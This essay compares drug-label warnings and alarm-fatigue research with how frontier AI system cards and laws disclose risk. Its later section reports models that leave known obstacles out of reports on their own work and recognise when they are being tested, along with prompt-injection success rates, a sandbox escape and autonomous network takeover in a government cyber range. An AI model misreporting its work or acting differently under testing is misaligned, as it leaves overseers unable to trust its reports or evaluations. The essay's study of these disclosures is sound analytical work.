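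A better study would compare how prescribing and injuries changed after both regulators acted on the same risks at about the same time, but only one used a boxed warning. The antidepressant warnings of 2003 and 2004 nearly fit this design. Britain was then an EU member and warned without a box, yet prescribing to young people fell further there than in the United States.

This is good evidence that a warning can have a large effect without a box, but it doesn't help much in deciding which format is better. The British regulator had advised doctors against using most of these drugs for depression in patients under 18, and the news coverage was intense. That advice and the publicity could explain the whole difference.

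### What the new EU law changes

The EU is about to replace the rules behind these documents. Its institutions reached a political agreement on new pharmaceutical legislation in December 2025, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026) reported that national governments adopted the package in September 2026. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November.

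The new directive and regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 December 2026. They enter into force on 23 December, and most of their provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines.

For patients, the most visible question was whether medicines would still come with a paper leaflet. The Commission's 2023 proposal, quoted in a position paper by the industry task force IATF, would have let each country choose paper leaflets, electronic leaflets or both, with paper as the default if a country made no rule. The independent drug bulletin Prescrire asked in an editorial, *Phasing out patient leaflets in paper form*, whether dropping paper was "eco-responsible or irresponsible". Even the IATF accepted that some patients would still need printed copies.

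Under the final deal, packs will contain both a paper leaflet and electronic information, for example through a QR code, and the Commission may not abolish paper leaflets across the EU, according to *Better shortage prevention and timelier access to medicines*, a summary by the European consumers' organisation BEUC. Redacción Médica's *Europa pone fecha a la obligación del prospecto electrónico para los medicamentos* (2026) reports that the electronic leaflet will become compulsory. An EMA pilot of electronic product information has already found the existing legal framework adequate, and a phased introduction is to follow (Pink Sheet's *EU Works Towards Phased Implementation Of Electronic Product Information*).

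A printed leaflet can't warn of a risk discovered after it was printed, but an electronic version can include the new warning on the day a regulator approves it. Software could also show a pregnant patient the warnings about pregnancy first, whereas a printed leaflet has the same order for every reader. But if the software also interrupted doctors or patients each time a warning changed, the label would work like an alarm, and people might learn to dismiss it.

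## Why people stop responding to frequent warnings

People can stop responding to frequent warnings for at least three reasons. The first is habituation, in which people respond less to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. This can happen even when every warning is correct. The second is learned distrust, which develops when people check many warnings, find nothing wrong, and come to expect the next one to be false too. The third is competition for attention, which can occur even when the warnings are accurate and the reader is seeing them for the first time. For example, a doctor with two minutes to read a drug label that lists 200 harms cannot take them all in.

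Habituation, distrust and crowded documents call for different remedies. A new colour or layout may counter habituation, but distrust will persist until there are fewer false warnings, and neither change shortens a crowded document. Hospitals tend to call all three problems alarm fatigue, which makes it hard to know what to fix.

### False alarms and learned distrust

How much people should trust a warning depends on its positive predictive value, the share of warnings given that turn out to be right. Suppose a danger is present in a share *p* of cases. A monitor gives a warning in a share *h* of the dangerous cases (the hit rate) and in a share *f* of the safe ones (the false-alarm rate). Correct warnings then make up *hp* of all cases and false warnings make up *f*(1 − *p*), so:

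positive predictive value = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If 1% of 10,000 cases are dangerous, a monitor with a hit rate of 95% catches 95 of those 100 cases. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it also gives 990 warnings in the 9,900 safe cases, so only 95 of its 1,085 warnings are right. This share, called the positive predictive value, is about 9%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would cut the false warnings to 99 and raise the positive predictive value to about 49%. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, raising the hit rate to 100% would still leave the positive predictive value at about 9%.

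Designers usually reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a warning, which means missing some real dangers. The review *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing* describes alert fatigue in prescribing software as this kind of trade-off. If a higher threshold cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 10% to 1% and the hit rate to 80%, about 45% of warnings would be correct, but the monitor would miss 20 dangerous cases instead of five. Anyone who reserves a top warning tier for a few risks similarly accepts that it will miss some real dangers.

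Hospital monitors have a positive predictive value near the bottom of this range. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes.

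Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled six types of heart rhythm problem and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most electrode readings, set off 45% of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too, so that patient alone does not explain the high rate.

Accuracy varied greatly by type of alarm. About two-thirds of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a deadly rhythm, were correct. The most frequent of the six alarms, for accelerated ventricular rhythm, was correct about 5% of the time. Treatment guidelines advise against treating that rhythm in hospital, so even a correct alarm can be useless. Drew and colleagues also counted 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, but only 12 episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which the guidelines support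 treatment. These counts exclude one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode.

Many alarms are also very brief. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A short delay before the alarm sounds would silence many of them, but it would also delay the alarm when a baby is in trouble.

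Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured this in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* by filming 36 nurses at a children's hospital. Only 12.9% of the alarms in intensive care and 1.0% of those on an ordinary ward needed any action. The researchers timed how long nurses took to check on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded in a room with no clinician in it. In intensive care, the estimated response time was 2.8 minutes if the patient's monitor had given fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, and 8.5 minutes if it had given 80 or more. On the ward, the corresponding estimates were 7.7 and 15.6 minutes.

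The sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were, so the result is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. A larger study at the same hospital, with 38 nurses and 100 patients, did make adjustments. It found that needless alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017).

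The nurses in the larger study typically took 10.4 minutes to respond to an alarm, but they responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. They were also about twice as fast with patients whose earlier alarms had needed intervention (5.5 minutes against 10.7), as we would expect if they learned which patients' alarms to trust. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, and Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses responded to these in under a minute on average. Fifty is a small number, but the result suggests that nurses can be slow to respond overall and still respond quickly to the alarms that matter.

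Responding selectively to alarms works badly when a patient is in danger and the alarm is a type that staff normally ignore. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms that nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing.

### Habituation to a familiar warning

Habituation is easier to isolate on a computer screen, where researchers can show people the same warning repeatedly. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes an experiment that used functional magnetic resonance imaging to track participants' brain activity while they looked at security warnings. Their brain response weakened by the second showing and kept declining with each repetition, more so for security warnings than for general software. However, a weaker brain response doesn't prove that the same people would ignore a warning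 when their own money was at stake.

The review also cites a study in which 53% of participants clicked through security warnings on a banking site and entered their passwords. The study doesn't show why they did this. Some may have stopped noticing such warnings, and others may have read the warning and decided that their bank's site was safe.

*A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) covers a 2019 attempt by Busse and colleagues to replicate a study on habituation to security warnings. They added a payment for participants and used a different statistical test, and they could not reproduce the original data. Because they changed the method, this doesn't refute the earlier study, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on any single browser experiment.

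*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) tracked one software alert at a Singapore hospital from the day it was introduced. The alert reminded doctors that a patient had had a urinary catheter for a long time and was at risk of infection. It came back every time someone opened the patient's record until a doctor ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason to keep it. The 1,152 doctors received it 66,049 times and dismissed it 91.2% of the time, usually within three seconds. The average time they spent on it fell from 5.90 seconds the first time they saw it to 2.43 seconds the 60th time.

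To estimate the role of habit, Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a score, *H*, which started at 0 and changed after every alert:

new *H* = *H* + *α* × (*a* − *H*)

Here *a* is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if not, and *α* sets how quickly habits form. If *α* is 0.05, a doctor's score would reach just over 0.5 after 14 dismissals in a row. Doctors with higher scores were more likely to dismiss the next alert at every level of seniority.

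The score is a weighted record of past dismissals, so it rises as much for a doctor who has a good reason for each dismissal as for one who clicks without thinking. The shorter viewing times are also ambiguous, because someone seeing a message for the 60th time already knows what it says.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found no habituation to six new reminders that prompted clinicians in New York primary care clinics to offer care such as vaccinations. They expected responses to peak early and then decline, but only a flu vaccine reminder followed that pattern, probably because many patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. However, these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been tired of reminders before the new ones arrived.

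Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Evidently only some alerts lose their effect over time, and nobody can yet predict which ones will.

### Competition for attention

Ancker and colleagues found much stronger evidence of overload. They studied 112 clinicians, who received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. For each additional reminder per patient visit, the likelihood that a clinician would accept a given reminder fell by 30%. If that pattern held over a wider range, three more reminders per visit would cut acceptance to about a third of its earlier level. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so the overload seems to come more from the number of reminders in each visit than from a full schedule.

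About a quarter of the reminders repeated an earlier one for the same clinician and patient within a year, and acceptance also fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a sign of uninformative alerts, so this finding could reflect distrust as well as overload. The study was observational, and patients who set off many reminders differ from those who set off few.

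A randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues, which Ancker and colleagues summarise, gives firmer evidence that the number of messages itself does harm. In the trial, which tested public health messages sent by email, fax or text, each additional message per week reduced recipients' odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. Because these messages were meant to be read and remembered, they resemble drug labels more closely than monitor alarms do.

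### Good reasons to ignore a warning

Researchers often measure alert fatigue by counting overrides, cases in which a doctor dismisses an alert and continues with the order. High override rates don't on their own show that doctors have stopped paying attention. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers who checked the patients' records judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Doctors often knew that the patient had tolerated the drug before, or planned to monitor the risk.

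For drug interactions alone, the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. This range probably reflects differences in the reviewers' standards as well as in the doctors' conduct. Still, all five studies in the review that examined adverse drug events linked inappropriate overrides to an increase in these events.

Many alerts require no action from the doctor. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit, a positive predictive value of about 9%. The rest did not matter for that patient or described a risk the doctor was already managing. A doctor who dismissed every alert would be right ten times out of eleven but would miss some real problems.

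People can stop responding to frequent alerts even when the alerts are labelled severe. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that one hospital's software classed as "very severe". Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of those overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Almost half of the alerts were for one combination of two types of blood thinner, and the software produced false alerts partly because it checked for interactions over too long a period. Too many harmless cases met the criteria for the top severity tier.

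Other alerts have faults that users could not overcome by paying more attention. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one meant to make nurses arrange an assessment for suicidal patients. It appeared for any patient with a diagnosis such as depression on their list of past problems, whatever the reason for the current admission, and nurses could not act on it from within the alert. When nurses dismiss an alert like that, its design is a more likely cause than fatigue.

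Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) argue in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* that alert fatigue is a state of mind and that behaviour is a poor measure of it. They interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some failed to notice alerts, and one described them as "part of the furniture". Others recognised alerts by their title or colours and dismissed them quickly without feeling fatigued, and a few of them found these alerts useful as prompts. Still others read alerts carefully and found the effort exhausting. Counting overrides would miss this last group and might wrongly count the second as fatigued. Interviews with 20 volunteers cannot show how common each experience is, but they do show that doctors can dismiss an alert quickly for different reasons.

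*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue, and that there is no good evidence of how strongly it depends on the number of alarms.

### Whether severity tiers help

The best-known test of severity tiers in prescribing software is *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009), which analysed 71,350 drug interaction alerts from two American teaching hospitals over one year. Both hospitals used the same service to detect interactions, but only one displayed the alerts differently according to severity. Doctors there accepted 29% of alerts, compared with 10% at the other hospital. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%.

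The 100% is not evidence of attention. An earlier study of outpatient clinics in the same health system, Paterno (2006), in *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level*, explains how the tiers worked:

| Tier | What the doctor had to do | Share of 16,603 alerts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Cancel one of the two drugs | 0.4% | 100% |
| Level 2 | Cancel a drug or give a reason for continuing | 22.7% | 46% |
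| Level 3 | Nothing, since the alert was only displayed | 76.9% | Not applicable |

At Level 1 the software used a hard stop, which prevented the doctor from continuing with both drugs. The tiered hospital in the 2009 study also had one. A boxed warning does not prevent a doctor from prescribing a drug, so the comparison of 100% with 34% is irrelevant to it. The nearest equivalent to a hard stop in drug regulation is a restriction on who may prescribe or dispense a drug.

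The moderately severe alerts are a fairer test, because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors accepted 29% of them at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. The study did not assign hospitals at random, however, so the doctors or patients may also have differed. A presentation slide on the same results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that the tiered hospital did better because fewer alerts interrupted its doctors. If so, the benefit came from making lower-tier alerts less intrusive, and making top-tier alerts more prominent might have achieved little on its own.

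Doctors at the untiered hospital accepted 34% of the most severe alerts but only 10% of the moderate ones, even though the software displayed both in the same way. They could apparently judge severity from the content to some extent. They still overrode two-thirds of the most severe alerts, so there was plenty of room for a clearer signal to help.

Removing a lower tier has produced a much smaller gain. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after a Baltimore hospital kept only its severe interaction alerts. Among orders that set off a single alert, the number of interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the share that doctors accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

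Even this modest rise may not be due to reduced fatigue. The researchers could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period, so doctors may have been accepting 3.9% of the severe ones all along. If fatigue had been the main problem, we would also expect doctors to heed the other alerts more often once there were fewer alerts overall. Instead, acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

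The number of interaction alerts that doctors accepted fell from 398 to 175. Some of the lost acceptances might have changed a prescription unnecessarily, but others might have protected a patient. The study did not measure harm to patients, so it does not show whether the hospital's tradeoff was worthwhile.

More recent work has tried to choose more carefully which alerts to remove. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports on a hospital that asked its doctors about 35 types of alert. One of the most disliked was a notice that a drug was powerful, which required no action. The hospital removed it, along with an alert about multiple prescriptions. Doctors' dislike is only a rough guide to an alert's value, but it is reasonable to start by removing warnings that lead to no decision.

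Tiers also depend on agreement about severity. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, which compared three drug interaction databases, recommends tiered alerts but calls for a common system of rating severity and evidence first. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single hospitals have shown that both tiering and software that learns which alerts to suppress are feasible. These results are far from proof that either approach makes patients safer.

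### From alarms to labels

None of these studies measured fatigue from boxed warnings. A boxed warning doesn't interrupt anyone the way an alarm does, so when a doctor doesn't respond to one, the simplest explanation may be that the doctor never opened the label. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* similarly observes that people rarely read privacy notices when they have to follow a link to reach them. Making boxed warnings rarer wouldn't help a doctor who doesn't read labels, unless that doctor stopped reading them because earlier ones were unhelpful.

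A fixed sign is the closest case to a printed label. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) cites research by Kim and Wogalter, who found that standard warning signs in industrial workplaces failed to hold workers' attention in the long term. They recommended changing or enhancing the signs. So people can stop noticing a warning even if it makes no sound. But workers pass a sign every day, far more often than most doctors open any one drug label.

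The FDA's uniform format for boxed warnings could make habituation more likely, since people who get used to ignoring a security warning in one program may ignore similar warnings in others. But it also helps doctors recognise a boxed warning immediately, and no experiment cited here compares the two effects.

People can learn to distrust a warning even when it is accurate. Suppose a boxed warning describes a fatal reaction that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor who prescribes the drug to 200 patients has about an 82% chance of never seeing a case (0.999^200), so to most such doctors the warning will feel like a false alarm. A warning about a rare catastrophe involving an AI model would be even more prone to this problem, because almost every user would go for years without seeing anything go wrong.

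Competition for attention is probably the explanation that applies best to AI labels, because it requires neither an interruption nor a long series of exposures. The trial of public health messages supports this, and a long drug label creates the same problem on a single page. This is as much a reason to keep documents short as to use boxed warnings rarely.

Doctors still appear to respond to new boxed warnings. New montelukast prescriptions dropped immediately after the drug received a boxed warning in 2020, although such warnings had been common for years. The warning may not explain the whole drop, and the response might have been larger if boxed warnings had been rarer.

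To test directly whether frequent boxed warnings lose their effect, researchers could randomly assign doctors to two groups that prescribe from simulated labels, with boxes on 5% of the labels for one group and 40% for the other. Both groups would then see the same new boxed drug. Researchers would need to record whether each doctor opened the label, looked at the box and could recall the risk, as well as what the doctor prescribed. If they didn't record who opened the label, they could not distinguish doctors who had tired of warnings from doctors who never read the label.

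## What warnings frontier AI models carry now

Developers warn about a frontier model's risks in two places. The system card is a long document for specialists, and the chat window shows the same line of small print about possible mistakes whatever the user asks. Neither helps much when a company is deciding whether to connect a model to its email, which is a harder decision than most chat users face.

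### What system cards put first

The most obvious problem is length. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, has 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a third-party archive. The card begins with a change log that includes a switch from British to American spellings. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also begins with a change log, though some of its entries are important. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Newer American drug labels also list recent changes on the first page, but below the boxed warning.

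Three cards from the autumn of 2026 differ in how soon a reader reaches the gravest finding:

| System card | First mention of the gravest finding | Full assessment | Declared level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Executive summary, after the gains in ability | Pages 17 to 32 | Between CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | First item of the safety overview, page 4 | From page 71 | Critical for cybersecurity |
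| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, 17 November | First two items of the safety overview | Soon after the opening sections | Both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry; Astra also High for AI self-improvement |

Both OpenAI cards start with seven points about safety. In the September card, for GPT-6 Astra, only the points on hacking and monitoring are bad news. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the November list, in which six of the seven points would worry a cautious reader. For instance, the new models are OpenAI's most capable yet at cybersecurity tasks, and they are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. GPT-6.2 Astra also shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. The November summary is a better warning, but it doesn't prove that the newer models are more dangerous, because OpenAI chose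 what to include both times.

Most of the points in both lists compare a model with an earlier one. A reader who doesn't know how well GPT-5.6 Sol resisted misuse learns little from being told that Astra resists it better. Absolute figures would help more, and the September card has some. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that the model will obey them. OpenAI reports that its models' resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about 21 of 10,000 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 377 before. A company that lets the model read incoming email needs this figure more than almost any other in the card, and it is in section 5.2, which starts on page 15.

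OpenAI ran many of its tests without the filters that protect the public product, and it chose prompts that earlier models had handled badly. It says the resulting absolute error rates do not represent ordinary use. A business customer who took them as a forecast would overestimate the danger, but might miss a real weakness by dismissing them.

Many customers will read only the launch announcement. The headings in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cover, in order, everyday work, professional documents, computer use, efficient coding, cybersecurity, safety and prices. When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it said the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, and referred readers to section 6.2.3.1 of the card for more. US drug advertisements generally have to include the main risks, but a model announcement can leave them to another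 document.

Someone checking the risks of one product may also need to read two or three documents with different dates. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists recent cards for a cybersecurity model, an image generator and an image classifier, along with addenda to the cards for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra. The addendum to the Astra card covers a separate model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

Experts skim system cards too. Mowshowitz, who reads them for a large audience, says that much of their content has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks exactly as one would expect, and that he did his best to skip it. Drug labels have grown long partly for the same defensive reason. Someone opening a system card for the first time lacks the experience that usually lets experts judge what to skip.

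When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a short model card and put the detailed assessment of dangerous abilities in a separate report. A short card is easier to read, but readers have to know that the other report exists.

The documents for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have often contained much less about danger. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a technical report that described the design, training and test scores of its V3 model at length but did not assess whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, came with safety tests, mainly of harmful answers and resistance to misuse. These examples are one and two years old, so they are weak evidence about the newest open models.

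Sparse documentation of open-weight models matters more because they are not far behind the frontier. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that they trailed it in cybersecurity by six to ten months. AISI has since measured narrower gaps, though it warns that these do not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability. If a lag of that size persists, an ability that one developer lists at the top of its card could appear within a year in a model without that warning.

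### What the danger levels mean

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each define their own levels of dangerous ability, test their own models, and decide which level a model has reached.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). A model rated High could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while one rated Critical could create new ways. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and a Critical model also needs them during development. That is why OpenAI encrypted stored copies of Astra and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules.

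Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds apply only to chemical and biological weapons. Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and sets an alert threshold below each one so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches that level. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical capability level.

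These scales can't be converted into one another. DANGER on a machine means the same thing whoever made it, but readers can't tell from "Critical" and "between CB-1 and CB-2" whether Astra or Mythos 5.1 is riskier, because the ratings concern different abilities. Each scale is more useful for comparing one company's models over time. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

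### The Critical rating and the test that supports it

OpenAI told the public about Astra's hacking ability four weeks before it released the model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. By the launch on 3 September, its position was that Astra met the critical threshold. The August statement made a weaker claim, but it was more useful to companies that run networks because it gave them time to prepare.

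A model can qualify for the rating in two ways. It can find unknown flaws and attack many well-defended systems unaided, or it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

SecurityWeek lists some of OpenAI's published results for Astra. The model found two previously unknown flaws on its own and broke out of a browser's sandbox to run commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. But it refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

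In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside tester Irregular reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in a test on real software and hardware, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, Elite. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that Irregular's grades do not closely match how difficult the challenges are for models. A model can therefore be rated Critical and still fail most of the hard challenges in a demanding test.

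#### The Zero Energy network

The most important outside evidence is in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, and represents the computers of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no weak route that the designers planted for models to find.

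In the task described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the model had no login details for the network but started on a computer that could reach it. AISI gave the model only a goal, which was to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator in the research part of the network. Recovering the password would give the model control of the Windows machines there.

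GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) had not seen in its ranges before. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a much easier AISI network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts, according to AISI.

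Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a failure rate *p* of up to about 22%. This limit comes from solving (1 − *p*)^12 = 0.05, the same reasoning that European regulators use for drug reactions with no observed cases. Even at that rate, an attacker who could make a few attempts would almost always get in, provided that the real network resembled the simulated one.

Whether it does depends on the conditions of the test. Zorz and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) report many of them, and most made the task easier:

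| Condition | Probable effect on the result |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Easier than with the public product |
| Automated defences ran, but no security team was watching | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off | Easier |
| The software had no security updates from September 2026 or later | Easier |
| A router error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start | Easier |
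| The models had no internet access | Harder |
| No human helped, and AISI did not use the best possible supporting software | Harder |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, since it had fewer ways in but was simpler to explore |

The router error matters most. AISI compares it to starting with a foothold inside the network, so the test is better evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from the internet. Turning a safeguard off does not weaken the evidence about the model's ability, but the result does not show what a member of the public could do with Astra.

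AISI had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra and ran its tests between 10 and 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI regards the result as a lower limit on what the models can do and thinks it supports OpenAI's Critical rating. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and AISI published its findings two weeks later. Early customers therefore had OpenAI's rating but not the full outside evidence for it.

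The episode also shows how a short warning can mislead, though its brevity isn't the cause. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and AISI had spent five months building the network, so some news reports said the model did in five hours what took people five months. As Thesis9 points out, this compares passing a test with building one. The two-sentence abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), includes both the purpose of the test and the fact that the safeguards were off.

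### What the law requires

Laws on frontier models require developers to provide a lot of information, but most of it is meant for authorities and the public rather than for the people who use the models.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation that regulators can request, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also give companies that build the model into their own products documentation explaining what it can and cannot do. This documentation is the closest AI equivalent of the summary of product characteristics (SmPC) for a European medicine, because it is meant for a professional who has to decide how to use the product. Unlike an SmPC, it does not have to be public, and no regulator approves the text in advance.

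Developers of models that pose a systemic risk have further duties under the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time it goes on the market. They publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the most complete account of a model's dangers may go only to the regulator.

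California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This threshold is far below the level of harm in OpenAI's framework, so a risk could be too small for OpenAI's top ratings and still belong in the California report.

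SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This protects readers from understatement, but no official checks the transparency report before release the way the FDA checks a drug label, or objects if the report contains too many warnings.

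New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

| Law | To authorities | To the public | To users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Technical documentation, model reports, serious incidents | Summary of training content; some risk summaries | Notice that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
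| California SB 53 | Critical incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework, report on each new model | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | Safety framework | None |

None of these laws requires a developer to put the most serious risk first, use a standard term for it, or keep its description within a set length. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a 300-page document in which readers have to search for the catastrophic risk. OpenAI voluntarily chose to start with the Critical rating, and it could arrange the next card differently.

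### Notices to people who use chatbots

Ordinary users receive two kinds of notice. Chatbot makers have voluntarily added a line about possible mistakes, typically with advice to check important information. State legislatures have focused on making sure users know they are talking to a machine.

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are mostly products designed to keep up a relationship with the user over many conversations. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force and that the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are worded to cover any bot that simulates human conversation, which could include general assistants. Every law but Hawaii's exempts chatbots for business purposes or other narrow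 functions.

All 12 laws require a clear notice that the user is communicating with AI. Some require it only at the start, and others require repeated or permanent notices in long conversations. New York's law requires one at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Someone who talks to a companion every day could see the same notice 365 times a year, and this kind of repetition leads to habituation. California requires a reminder and a suggestion to take a break every three hours for users the company knows are minors.

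These notices identify the product but do not describe a risk. California's law also requires companies to warn users, though vaguely, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

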